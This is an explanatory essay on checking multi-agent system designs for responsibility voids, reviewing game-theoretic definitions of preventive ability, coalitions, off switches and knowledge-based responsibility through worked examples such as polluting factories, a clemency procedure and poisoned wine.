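# Checking before deployment that a multi-agent system leaves no responsibility voids

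## What a responsibility void is, and how a group of agents is modelled as a game

A responsibility void occurs when several agents' choices lead to a harmful outcome for which none of them is responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees give an example in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Two friends agree to meet but forget to discuss where. Each has to choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central without knowing where the other is going, and the other is equally likely to go to either. They go to different places and miss each other. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing differently.

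Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be an agent, able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong; her conduct must have contributed causally to the outcome; and she must have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A void occurs when people's actions combine to produce an outcome and nobody meets all three conditions. The friends fail only the third. Their case is harmless, but Braham and van Hees also mention the gas leak at Bhopal, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility. They also argue that if somebody always has to answer for a serious harm, the people who make the decisions have a reason to prevent it from happening again.

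Researchers in logic and multi-agent systems (the study of systems in which several people or programs act and affect one another) have turned the condition about avoidance into something a designer can compute. They model the system as a game before anyone builds it, then check, for each harm the game can reach, whether some agent or group could have prevented it.

Much of this literature calls a void a "responsibility gap", a phrase that also has another use. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was concerned with machines that keep learning while they operate. Suppose a vehicle on Mars steers by what it has learned about the terrain and drives into a hole. The operator sent no command that caused the fall, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that no human had enough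 control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, compare the two uses and describe this one as a lack of moral agency in whoever would normally be responsible, as with minors, animals and often AI systems. A void like the one in the example of the two friends can arise without a machine. Both friends are competent adults, and the void comes from how their choices combine, which Duijf and Van De Putte call the problem of no hands.

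The two problems can occur together. A check for voids assumes that every agent in the model can bear responsibility, or that someone else can bear it on the agent's behalf. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that for now the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

### Agents, states and strategies

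The usual model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the system can be in. In every state, each agent has at least one available action, and all agents choose at the same time. A next-state rule determines the following state from their combined actions. Labels record what is true in each state, and the label that matters here is whether the designer counts the state as a harm.

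Naumov and Tao's example of the two-person rule for American Minuteman II missiles illustrates the parts of the game. The agents are the President and two launch officers. In the first state, the President either orders a launch or does not. If the President orders one, the system moves to a second state, in which each officer either turns a key or does not. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both, and the missiles launch only if both officers turn their keys together. Formally, all three agents act in both states, but the next state depends only on the President's action in the first and only on the officers' actions in the second. A model of simultaneous choices can therefore also represent agents who take turns.

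A play is one complete run of the model, such as an order, two turned keys and a launch. A strategy is a rule that specifies an agent's action in each state, and a coalition is any set of one or more agents that could act on a joint plan.

Alur and colleagues introduced the operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, read "the coalition Γ can ensure that". They explain it as a contest in which one side makes all the choices of the agents in Γ and the other side makes everybody else's. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the first side has a strategy that brings about φ from there, however the second side plays. If Γ contains every agent, the formula means only that φ is possible. If Γ is empty, it means that φ will happen whatever anyone does. For coalitions in between, the agents outside Γ are treated as opponents. They may in fact be friendly or careless, but Γ counts as able to ensure φ only if its strategy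 works against even the worst combination of their choices.

Preventive ability is the case in which φ says that the harm never occurs. With the sign □ for "at every moment from now on", a coalition has preventive ability in a state if

⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ □ ¬harm

is true there. Let the harm be a launch. In the first state each of the three agents has preventive ability: the President can withhold the order, and either officer can plan to leave the key alone. Once the order is out, the officers keep the ability and the President has lost it.

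An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and the agent had preventive ability in some state along the play. The idea comes from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the principle of alternative possibilities, that a person is morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt stated the principle to attack it, and whether ability is what makes an agent morally responsible remains open. In the formal definition, "could have done otherwise" means having a strategy that prevents the harm whatever the others do. Naumov and Tao (2019) had earlier applied the same test to whole coalitions in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*.

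By this definition, all three agents are responsible for a launch. But suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the harm is a failure to retaliate. If the President withholds the order, nobody is responsible under the definition. The President could not have guaranteed a strike, because both officers also had to turn their keys, and the officers could not have guaranteed one either. The same rule therefore has a void for a failure to retaliate but not for a launch, so a design can be called free of voids only with respect to a given list of harms.

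### Four games with one simultaneous choice

Jiang and Naumov illustrate the definition with four cases in which everyone chooses once and at the same time. In one, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light as he approached an intersection, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time ran into the back of his car.

| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncle brakes** | collision | collision |
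| **Uncle continues** | no collision | no collision |

In a table like this, an agent can guarantee safety if one of his own rows or columns contains no harm. The uncle has such a row, because he could have driven on. Both of the driver's columns contain a collision, so the driver could not have guaranteed safety. The uncle alone is therefore counterfactually responsible. This result is odd, since he obeyed the law and broke his neck, but it follows from a definition that measures power over the outcome and ignores fault.

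The next case, originally Joe Halpern's, has two factories on a river whose fish die only if both factories pollute.

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
| **Factory A does not** | fish live | fish live |

If the fish die, both factories are responsible, because each could have saved them by not polluting, whatever the other did. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it a defect, since each factory can pollute and then blame the other. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) take nearly the opposite view. They want at least a chosen number of agents to be responsible for every harm, so that if one errs or goes rogue, another can still step in. Whether two responsible agents are worse than one seems to depend on whether the designer worries more about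 agents making excuses after a harm or about agents failing to prevent it.

In the third case, a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour at an opening ceremony. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue, and the organisers disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed the team's place alone. Whatever colour Ann picked, both men might have picked others, and whatever colour either man picked, Ann might have picked a different one and the other man might have failed to match her. There is therefore a void, of the same kind as in the friends' missed meeting. Ann and either man could have guaranteed the place by agreeing on a colour. Bob and Charles could not, because two men cover at most two of the three colours and Ann might have worn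 another.

In the last case, a death row prisoner petitions for clemency and later turns out to have been innocent. In many American states, he survives only if both a clemency board and the governor support him.

| | Governor grants | Governor does not grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Board supports** | prisoner lives | execution |
| **Board does not support** | execution | execution |

Every row and every column contains an execution, so the board and the governor could have guaranteed the prisoner's life only by acting together. If both refuse, neither is responsible under the definition. The split of power that produces the void is also a safeguard. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023), which models the procedure as it stood in Montana, notes that states set up such boards to keep governors from corruption and favouritism. Letting the agents decide in turn can remove some voids,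 but not this one.

Many readers will feel that a board that refuses an innocent man is still responsible, and it is under some definitions. One is responsibility for *seeing to it*, which Shi and others study alongside the counterfactual kind. Roughly, an agent sees to an outcome if her own action guaranteed it and it could have turned out otherwise. A refusal by either party guarantees the execution, so each party that refuses is responsible in this sense. In the river case, neither factory's pollution guarantees that the fish die, so neither factory sees to it, although each could have prevented it. Nobody on the salsa team is responsible under either definition, since no single choice of costume guarantees disqualification.

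There is also no void in the clemency case under Braham and van Hees's criterion. It requires only that the agent has an option that makes it less likely to contribute to the outcome, and a board that supports the petition contributes nothing to the execution, whatever the governor does. A test that requires an option guaranteed to prevent the outcome is stricter, so fewer agents are responsible and more outcomes count as voids. The benefit for a designer is that any agent that passes the stricter test could have stopped the harm alone.

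Who is responsible depends as much on how the harm is described as on how responsibility is defined. Mohsen and Naumov place three factories among three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory must dump a pollutant into one of the two lakes it borders, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. If two factories dump into lake B and the harm is described as dead fish in lake B, both are responsible, because each could have used its other lake. But doing so might have killed the fish there instead. Mohsen and Naumov therefore count dead fish in any lake as the harm. Because the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that this harm will not occur.

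### Responsibility before and after the fact

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines one notion of responsibility for harms that could still be prevented and another for harms that have already happened. A group is forward responsible for a harm in a given state if it can prevent the harm from that state and no smaller group within it can. After a history that ended in the harm, a group is backward responsible if it could have prevented the harm from some state in that history and no smaller group within it could have done so from any state in the history. The condition on smaller groups excludes bystanders, since adding a bystander to a group that can prevent a harm produces a larger group that can also prevent it, but gives no reason to hold the bystander responsible. Under both definitions, a group can prevent a harm only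 if it has a strategy its agents could follow given what they know, which means each agent acts the same way in states it cannot tell apart.

In the paper's example, four leaders can each drop a pill into a king's cup. N and E carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, and W and S carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. One gram of either substance cancels one gram of the other, and the king dies if 4 or more grams of either are left over. N and E have access to the cup first, each acting independently, and then W and S do. All four drop their pills, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies. No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival whatever the others did, but four groups could have. W and S could have done so if W had dropped the pill and S had held back, since no more than 3 grams of either substance could then have remained. N and S could have done so by both holding back, and so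 could E and S. N, E and W could have done so if E had dropped the pill and the other two had held back. These four groups are backward responsible for the king's death.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues state a theorem that a group is backward responsible for a harm, given a history, if and only if it was forward responsible in some state of that history. One direction is immediate, because a backward responsible group had preventive ability in some state of the history, and no smaller group within it had that ability in any state, including that one.

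The other direction needs a qualification, because a smaller group may gain the ability later. In the clemency procedure with the board deciding first, neither party can save the prisoner alone at the start, but the two together can, so the pair is forward responsible. Once the board supports the petition, the governor can save the prisoner without further help, but refuses. The governor is then a smaller group that had the ability, so the pair is no longer minimal and the governor alone is backward responsible. Read literally, the theorem can therefore be wrong about which group to blame.

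If some group had preventive ability anywhere on a path to harm, then at least one group is backward responsible. One can find such a group by dropping members from the original group until no smaller group within it had the ability at any point on the path. If no group ever had the ability, no group is backward responsible.

Before deployment, a designer can work out which groups have preventive ability in each state. If a path leads to harm without passing through a state where any agent or group could have prevented it, nobody will be responsible for harm on that path. A designer who finds such a path can still change the design. For the other paths to harm, the designer can list the candidates for blame in advance, and an investigator with a record of the states the system went through can later determine which candidate was to blame.

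## When a design counts as free of voids

A design is void-free if every path to harm passes through a state in which someone could still have prevented the harm. To make this exact, the designer supplies a game with an initial state, a list of harms, and a list of eligible coalitions, which are the coalitions the designer accepts as bearers of responsibility. Take any path q₀, q₁, …, qₙ that starts in the initial state q₀ and first reaches a harm in qₙ. The design is void-free if every such path has an earlier state qᵢ, with i < n, in which

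⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ □ ¬harm

is true for some eligible coalition Γ. Mohsen and Naumov give the same definition for single agents and call such a design gap-free.

The coalition may differ from path to path, and it doesn't need to be able to prevent the outcome from the start. Suppose a dispatcher sends each job to one of two reviewers, and the reviewer who receives it can reject it. At the start, neither reviewer can guarantee that no harmful job gets through, because the dispatcher may send a harmful job to the other reviewer. The dispatcher can't guarantee it either, because both reviewers may be careless. The design is still void-free with coalitions of one agent, because on each path the reviewer who received the job could have rejected it.

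Together, the two reviewers can prevent the harm from the start, as a general theorem implies. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) proved in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* that, in games where no player forgets what they have done or learned, a coalition that contains a responsible group for every harmful play could have prevented the harm from the beginning by acting together.

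A design free of voids can still lead to harm, because a reviewer who could have rejected a job may approve it. A design that cannot lead to harm also counts as free of voids, because it has no harmful path to examine.

### All agents together, or one at a time

The game does not determine which coalitions are eligible. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) mentions testing for voids in advance as one use of a formal measure of responsibility. It puts no restriction on which agents can form a group and leaves that decision to the modeller. This decision matters more to the check than any other, because adding an eligible coalition can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. A designer can therefore get almost any design to pass by adding coalitions.

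The longest list includes the coalition of all agents. With that list, if every agent always knows the current state, the check passes exactly when the harm is avoidable, meaning at least one play from the initial state never reaches it.

To prove this, call a state open if at least one play from it never reaches the harm. The first step of such a play leads to an open state, so in every open state some combination of actions, one for each agent, makes the next state open too. Let all the agents adopt the joint strategy of choosing such a combination in every open state. If the initial state is open, the system then stays in open states forever, and no open state is a harm. No agent is outside the coalition to interfere, so the coalition of all agents has preventive ability in the initial state. Every path begins there, so the check passes. If the initial state is not open, every play from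 it reaches the harm whatever the agents do, so no coalition has preventive ability at any point and the check fails.

The check becomes trivial at the step about interference, because when nobody is outside the coalition, being able to prevent a harm only means that the harm is avoidable.

The earlier examples of voids (the friends who missed each other, the salsa team, and the board and governor who refused clemency) all pass this version of the check. Treating all agents as one coalition has the same effect as handing every decision to one agent. Mohsen and Naumov describe a company with six factories around three lakes, where four portions of pollutant kill the fish in a lake and a single AI agent called Red picks the lake for each factory. Because Red can spread the pollutant evenly, the design has no void, however badly Red behaves.

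One axiom in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) requires that, in cases without chance or ambiguity where not every outcome is bad, some group is at least partly responsible for each bad outcome. If any group may be responsible and responsibility means having been able to prevent the outcome, the proof above shows that every game with perfect information meets this requirement. The axiom then doesn't help a designer choose between designs.

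At the other extreme, only single agents can count as responsible, and many ordinary designs have voids. Naumov and Tao use a Senate with two members, who vote by paper ballot, and a Vice President who breaks ties. Suppose the harm is that a bad bill passes. If both senators vote for it, there is a void, because no one could have stopped it alone. Had either senator voted against it, the Vice President could still have broken the tie in its favour. If the bill passes after a tie, the Vice President is responsible.

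Naumov and Tao contrast this with a dean who can either make a decision or delegate it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the design still counts as free of voids because the dean could have made the decision alone. If a design has a responsible agent for every outcome, good or bad, then on every path some agent has the power to decide alone, as the dean does. Naumov and Tao therefore call such designs elected dictatorships.

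Letting agents act in turn, so that each sees what earlier agents have done, does not always help. Mohsen and Naumov return to their example of three factories, where two portions of pollutant kill the fish in a lake. Factory 1 dumps into lake A or B, then factory 2 into B or C, then factory 3 into A or C. Six of the eight paths kill fish. On two of them, factory 3 could have saved the fish by using its other lake. On the remaining four, no factory could have saved the fish alone. For example, if factory 1 has used lake A and factory 2 lake C, both lakes open to factory 3 already hold a portion.

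If pairs are eligible, this design passes only because of factories 2 and 3, which can always spread the pollutant over the two lakes that factory 1 has left clean. Factories 1 and 2 cannot prevent the harm, because factory 3 can always pick a lake that already holds a portion. Factories 1 and 3 cannot prevent it either, because factory 2 can always leave factory 3 without a safe choice. Mohsen and Naumov describe this in terms of ownership, where a company that controls factories 2 and 3 closes the void but one that controls factories 1 and 2 does not.

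### Limits on size, communication and ownership

Between the two extremes, a designer needs a rule for which coalitions to accept. The simplest rule is to accept coalitions of up to k agents. Setting k to 1 gives the single-agent check, and setting it to the total number of agents gives the trivial one. The smallest k for which a design passes is the number of agents who would have had to cooperate, in the worst case, to prevent the harm. It is 2 for the salsa team and for the three factories acting in turn. If the factories act at the same time, it is 3, because only all of them together could have guaranteed that the fish survive.

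This number depends on what counts as one agent. In *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yazdanpanah and Dastani imagine a congress of five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, in which a bill needs six votes and each party votes as a bloc. Suppose the harm is that the bill passes. The Democrats can block it alone, so the design counts as free of voids with k = 1. If the ten members vote as individuals under the same rules, it takes five of them to block the bill, so k has to be 5.

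A size limit also ignores whether the members of a coalition could have worked together. Ann and Bob make a coalition of two, but they forgot to talk about costumes. A designer can instead accept only coalitions whose members can communicate, but must then decide what they can communicate and when. Agents who can talk only beforehand can agree on a plan, but each must then act on what they see for themselves. Yazdanpanah and colleagues model groups this way. Baier and colleagues treat a coalition as a single player whose members share everything they know while the game runs. If one agent sees a warning light and another controls the valve, they can prevent a leak under Baier and colleagues' definition, but may be unable to under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition. A designer who uses Baier and colleagues' definition for agents who have no way to communicate will miss real voids.

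Under the remaining rule, a coalition is eligible if one named person or firm answers for everything its members do. This draws on Shi's point that some agents who affect an outcome are not proper subjects of responsibility. Guardians may have to answer for young children, and Shi thinks the same holds for autonomous agents and their designers. The rule suits systems built from software agents, but if one firm owns all of them, the coalition of all agents is eligible and the design passes whenever the harm is avoidable. It may be right to hold the firm responsible, but passing doesn't show whether any part of the system could have stopped the harm.

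Another approach, which considers only single agents, is to check whether one of them could have prevented the void itself (Jiang and Naumov 2025, *Higher-Order Responsibility*). In Shi's example, a real clemency case in Montana, the legislature was considering a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. If the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition, Shi finds that nobody is responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison. The legislature could have prevented this void by passing the bill, because the governor would then have been responsible.

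If nobody could have prevented the void, one can ask who could have prevented that situation, and so on. Shi proved that in any finite game tree where the harm is not certain from the start, repeating the question enough times always identifies a responsible agent. A design would therefore fail a check that allowed any number of repetitions only if the harm were inevitable. The same is true of a check that treats the coalition of all agents as eligible to be responsible.

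### Surplus members

In the congress with party blocs, any group that includes the Democrats can block the bill, and so can the Greens and Republicans together. Under minimality, a group can be responsible only if no smaller group within it can also block the bill, so the only candidates for blame are the Democrats alone and the Greens with the Republicans.

Minimality determines whom to blame but usually doesn't affect whether a design passes. If a coalition has preventive ability, removing surplus members until none are left gives a smaller coalition that still has it. The smaller coalition is normally eligible too, because it meets any size limit the larger one met, and a firm that answers for every agent in the larger coalition also answers for those in the smaller one.

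The exception is a rule that makes an institution eligible to bear responsibility, but not its parts. Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote, and the design treats the board as a bearer of responsibility but not its members or factions. Any three members could have carried the vote, so the full board has more members than it needs, but the groups of three are not eligible. A designer who required eligible coalitions to be minimal would find a void, although the board clearly could have prevented the harm. The designer should check for ability first, and then remove members only as long as the coalition stays eligible.

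Yazdanpanah and Dastani note that the empty group satisfies their definition of responsibility exactly when the harm is impossible. This case does not affect the check, which examines only states on a path to harm.

### Two agents and a human approver

Suppose agents A and B each write half of a data set, and each simultaneously chooses format 1 or format 2. The data is corrupted if the formats differ, so two of the four possible plays end in harm. Whichever format A picks, B may pick the other, so A has no strategy that guarantees intact data. Neither does B, for the same reason. The initial state is the only state before the harm, so if only single agents can be held responsible, the design has a void on both harmful plays. A and B together can prevent the harm by agreeing on format 1, but they are also the coalition of all agents, so this shows only that the harm is avoidable.

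The structure is common in the literature. Baier and colleagues use two players who each choose heads or tails, and the harm is that their choices differ. Hiller and colleagues use two autonomous vehicles heading towards each other, which crash unless both move to their right or both to their left.

If we add a human approver, H, who sees the formats A and B chose and then either releases the data or halts the run, there are eight plays.

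| Formats chosen | H releases | H halts |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks 1, B picks 1** | intact data | no data |
| **A picks 1, B picks 2** | corrupted data | no data |
| **A picks 2, B picks 1** | corrupted data | no data |
| **A picks 2, B picks 2** | intact data | no data |

The harm now occurs in two of the eight plays. In one, A picks 1, B picks 2 and H releases the data. In the initial state, neither A nor B has preventive ability as a single agent, because the other may pick differently and H may then release the data. H has it, since H can plan to halt the run. After the mismatch, H still has the ability, and A and B have no moves left. The same holds for the other play, in which A picks 2 and B picks 1. Every path to harm therefore has an earlier state in which H alone could have prevented it, so the design passes when only single agents are considered.

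If pairs are eligible, A and B together are also candidates for blame, because they could have agreed on a format in the initial state. A and H could also have prevented the harm, as could B and H, but neither pair is a candidate because H could have done so alone. The candidates are therefore H alone and the pair A and B.

### The off switch

Any design passes with single agents if we add an agent who can halt the system in any state before the harm, whatever the other agents do, provided that the halted state is not itself a harm. Under the definitions, the new agent has preventive ability in the initial state, because halting at once prevents the harm, and every path begins in that state. This holds even if the new agent sees nothing of what the others are doing, since halting at once requires no information. It also holds whether or not anyone would think it fair to blame the holder of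 the switch. H's part in this result therefore has little to do with data formats, and the rest of the design can stay as bad as it was, with A and B no better at matching their formats than before.

A designer can respond by counting a halted run as a harm too. In the example, the harm is then any failure to deliver intact data, which occurs in six of the eight plays. If the formats match and H halts, H is responsible, because H could have released the data. In the other four harmful plays, the formats differ, so the data cannot arrive intact whatever H does. No agent or pair of agents could have guaranteed delivery, since a remaining agent could always have spoiled it. These four plays are now voids unless all three agents count as one coalition.

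Mohsen and Naumov similarly count dead fish in any lake as the harm. Naumov and Tao go further by requiring a responsible agent for every outcome, including good ones. Veto power alone does not meet their definition, because when the veto is used, someone must also have been able to guarantee the opposite outcome.

Counting every halted run as a harm is sometimes too blunt, because halting is the right thing to do when the formats differ. A more precise remedy is to require that the preventing strategy leave harmless runs untouched. An ordinary strategy fixes one action for each agent in each state. Replace it with a rule that lists, for each state, every combination of actions the coalition may choose. The coalition then has selective preventive ability in a state if some rule meets two conditions:

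- If the coalition keeps to the rule from that state on, the harm never occurs, whatever the other agents do.
- Every play from that state that never reaches the harm is still possible under the rule.

The stricter check requires every path to harm to include a state before the harm in which some eligible coalition has selective preventive ability. It comes directly from the definitions of play, harm and coalition, not from a published theorem.

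Always halting meets the first condition but violates the second, because it rules out the two plays in which intact data arrives. A better rule is for H to halt if the formats differ and take either action if they match. This rule excludes only the two harmful plays, so the design passes the stricter check as long as H can tell whether the formats match.

A and B do not have selective ability as a pair, because their plan to agree on a format would also rule out the harmless plays in which they disagree and H halts.

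Testing for selective ability doesn't require searching through all possible rules. The test covers every open state that the system can reach from the state in question by passing only through open states. In each one, the coalition's own actions must determine whether the next state is open, whatever the other agents do. If some combination of the coalition's actions could lead either to an open state or to one from which harm is inevitable, depending on what the others do, then no rule will work, because the second condition requires the rule to include that combination and the first requires the rule to exclude it.

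Whether a design passes this test can depend on when its off switch is used. Suppose H must decide whether to halt the run at the same time as A and B choose their formats. The ordinary check still passes, because H can still halt. The stricter one fails for single agents, because letting the run continue is harmless if the formats match and harmful if they differ. An approver who decides after the other agents have acted, just before the harm would occur, can stop only the harmful runs, but one who decides in advance must either stop every run or risk the harm.

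The stricter check can also reject good designs. Under the two-person rule for missiles, either officer can prevent a launch by not turning a key. But turning one key is harmless if the other officer does nothing, so a plan never to turn it rules out some harmless plays. Only the two officers together have selective ability, although nobody would object to one of them refusing. A designer can avoid this by applying the second condition only to harmless plays worth protecting. If these are the two plays in which intact data arrives, A and B regain the ability as a pair, provided they can choose jointly. They may then use either format, as long as both use the same one.

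Baier and colleagues impose a related but weaker condition when they assign responsibility for a past play. The preventing strategy must match what the coalition actually did up to the state where it could have prevented the harm, but it can affect other plays in any way. The strategy of always halting meets this condition, because H had done nothing before the moment of decision.

The choice of eligible coalitions matters just as much under the stricter check. The actions of all agents together always determine the next state, so under perfect information the coalition of all agents has selective ability in every open state. If that coalition is eligible, the stricter check also passes whenever the harm is avoidable.

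## Knowing how to prevent the harm

The check as defined so far assumes that every agent knows the current state. Real agents often see only part of it, and an agent may then have a strategy that would prevent a harm without knowing which strategy it is. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this in *Constructive Knowledge* with a robber trying to open a safe. He has one attempt, because a wrong code locks him in the vault. He has a strategy that opens the safe, which is to type the correct code, and he knows that such a strategy exists. But he does not know the code, so he cannot be sure of opening the safe.

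Suppose that a rescuer stands there instead and that someone is trapped inside. She types a wrong code and the person dies. She had a strategy that would have saved him, so a designer who ignored her lack of knowledge would conclude that this harm has a responsible agent. The mistake comes from confusing two claims about the states she considers possible, one for each code:

- For every such state, there is a strategy that prevents the harm.
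- There is one strategy that prevents the harm in every such state.

The rescuer knows that a strategy exists if the first claim is true, but she knows how to prevent the harm only if the second is also true.

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) apply the distinction to a road accident. The brakes of a self-driving truck fail as it approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees that the truck isn't slowing down. She knows that either braking or accelerating will avoid a collision, but she can't tell which because she doesn't know the truck's exact speed. She brakes and they collide, although accelerating would have saved her. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible, and under their definition she is not to blame. If the car is also self-driving and has received the truck's exact speed by radio, it knows that accelerating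 will work, and it is to blame if it brakes.

### Uniform strategies

The model links any two states that an agent cannot tell apart. The robber's links connect all states that differ only in the code. An agent must have the same actions available in linked states, because otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. A uniform strategy assigns the same action to all linked states. A coalition's uniform strategy consists of one uniform strategy for each member.

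This restriction excludes plans that nobody could carry out, such as "type whatever code the banker has set". Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe. Once the banker sets it to 23087, the uniform strategy "type 23087 whatever the code is" works. An agent with one move left can make any action a uniform strategy by planning to take it in every state. Restricting agents to uniform strategies makes the check harder to compute, but does not by itself ensure that they know what to do.

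A definition must also specify the starting states from which the strategy has to succeed. A coalition has preventive ability *judged from the actual state* if it has a uniform strategy that prevents the harm when starting from the system's actual state. It has *known* preventive ability if a single uniform strategy prevents the harm when starting from any state the coalition considers possible. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls these objective and subjective ability and compares the second to card games such as poker or bridge, where a player looks for a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold.

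A coalition always considers the actual state possible, so a coalition that knows how to prevent a harm can also prevent it when ability is judged from the actual state alone. A check that requires this knowledge therefore finds at least as many voids as one that requires only the ability. The two checks agree in any state that the coalition can identify with certainty, which usually includes the initial state.

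### Two published conditions

The 2019 definition by Yazdanpanah and colleagues allows only uniform strategies, but it tests each strategy from only one state in the history, the actual one. Baier and colleagues object that an agent may then be responsible in one play but not in another, even though it did the same thing on the same information in both.

In an example from the 2019 paper, a traveller about to cross a desert has two enemies. The first may poison the water in his canteen before he leaves, and the second may later empty it. If the water is clean and the second enemy empties the canteen, the second enemy is responsible, because leaving it alone would have saved the traveller. If the water is poisoned, the traveller will die whatever the second enemy does, so the second enemy is not responsible on his own. Baier and colleagues avoid this difference by requiring a coalition's strategy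 for preventing the harm to work from every state the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one.

In their firing squad example, ten marksmen know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but not which. The man with the live bullet could have saved the prisoner alone by not firing, but no marksman knew that his not firing would be enough. Only all ten together could have been sure. So the smallest coalition that could have prevented the death has one member if ability is judged from the actual state, and ten if its members must have known that they could prevent it.

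Requiring that an agent knew how to prevent the harm can also excuse too much. In the desert example, the second enemy is no longer responsible on his own even if the water was clean and he emptied the canteen, because he could not rule out that the traveller would have died of poison anyway. Baier and colleagues handle such cases with a separate notion of causal responsibility, under which a player is responsible if a different choice would have avoided the harm while the other players' strategies stayed the same.

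Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, build knowledge into the definition itself. In its simplest form, a group G is responsible for a harm if the harm has occurred, no smaller group within G meets the following condition, and G itself does:

Y ∃δ E_G [δ] ¬harm

Y means "in the previous state", E_G means "everyone in G knows that", and [δ] means "after G takes the joint action δ, whatever the others do". Because "there is a joint action" comes before "everyone knows", there must be a single joint action that every member knows prevents the harm.

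### The poisoned wine

The earlier example of the king and the four leaders gives different results under the two conditions. N holds 1 gram of poison and E holds 3, while W holds 3 grams of antidote and S holds 5. Leaving 4 grams of either in the cup is fatal. W and S act second, and neither sees what N and E did or what the other is doing. The table shows what is left in the cup in each of the 16 plays.

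| Poison already in the cup | Neither W nor S drops | Only W drops | Only S drops | Both drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g (N and E held back) | nothing | 3 g antidote | 5 g antidote, king dies | 8 g antidote, king dies |
| 1 g (only N dropped) | 1 g poison | 2 g antidote | 4 g antidote, king dies | 7 g antidote, king dies |
| 3 g (only E dropped) | 3 g poison | nothing | 2 g antidote | 5 g antidote, king dies |
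| 4 g (N and E dropped) | 4 g poison, king dies | 1 g poison | 1 g antidote | 4 g antidote, king dies |

The king dies in seven plays, the same seven as in the paper's diagram of the game. Judged from the actual state, S, acting alone, could have saved him by holding back in the five deadly plays in the top three rows. W could also have saved him alone in one of these, the play in the third row. In the bottom row, neither could have saved him alone, because whatever one did, the other could still have made the cup deadly. N and E cannot guarantee his survival alone at any point. If only single agents are eligible, five of the seven plays therefore have a responsible agent and two are voids.

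If agents must know that their strategy works, all seven plays are voids for single agents. S cannot tell the four rows apart, and holding back fails if the cup contains 4 grams of poison and W holds back too. Dropping the pill could kill the king in any row. W has no action that is safe in every row either. But if W drops his pill and S doesn't, the king survives in all four rows, so the pair has known ability on every path to his death.

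When all four leaders drop their pills, four groups are responsible: N and S, E and S, W and S, and the trio N, E and W. At the start, each group could have prevented all seven deaths, but once N and E have acted, only the pair W and S can still save the king. If N and E hold back and W and S drop their pills, the responsible groups under the 2019 definition are instead S alone and the trio N, E and W. S has the same information and does the same thing in both plays.

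Yazdanpanah and colleagues also divide responsibility among the leaders using the Shapley value, which measures how much difference an agent makes on average as groups form one member at a time. When all four drop their pills, S gets a half, and N, E and W get a sixth each. N's share equals E's, although his pill weighs a third as much, because the Shapley value depends on which groups need him.

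The 2026 condition looks back only one step, to a point where N and E have already acted. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest extending it to two steps by nesting: everyone in the group must know of a first joint action after which everyone will know of a second one that prevents the harm. W and S meet this condition, but N and S do not, even though their plan to hold back works. After N holds back, S still can't see how much poison is in the cup, so he knows that holding back is safe only if he trusts N to have kept to the plan, which the nested formula doesn't let him do. E and S fail for the same reason, as does the trio. Whether a group has known ability over several steps can therefore depend on whether its members may assume that the others have done their part.

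### The approver who cannot see the formats

In the earlier data example, A and B each chose a format, and an approver, H, saw the formats before releasing the data or halting the run. Suppose H now sees only that the data is ready. The four combinations of formats look the same to H, so H has only two uniform strategies, always release or always halt.

H needs no information to halt every time, so the ordinary check still passes with H alone, even if it requires known ability. For the stricter check, which protects harmless runs, H's rule must now permit the same actions in states that H cannot tell apart. If it permits a release when the formats match, it also permits one when they differ, so no uniform strategy stops the corrupted data without also blocking harmless releases. H no longer has selective ability, and the stricter check fails for single agents.

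The result is also worse if the designer counts any failure to deliver intact data as the harm. If H sees the formats, H is responsible in two of the six harmful plays, where the formats match but H halts. If H can't see them, H is still responsible in those two plays when ability is judged from the actual state, because releasing would have delivered the data. But H couldn't have known that, so if responsibility requires knowing how to prevent the harm, all six plays are voids for single agents. Considering pairs of agents doesn't remove these voids as long as A and B cannot see each other's formats.

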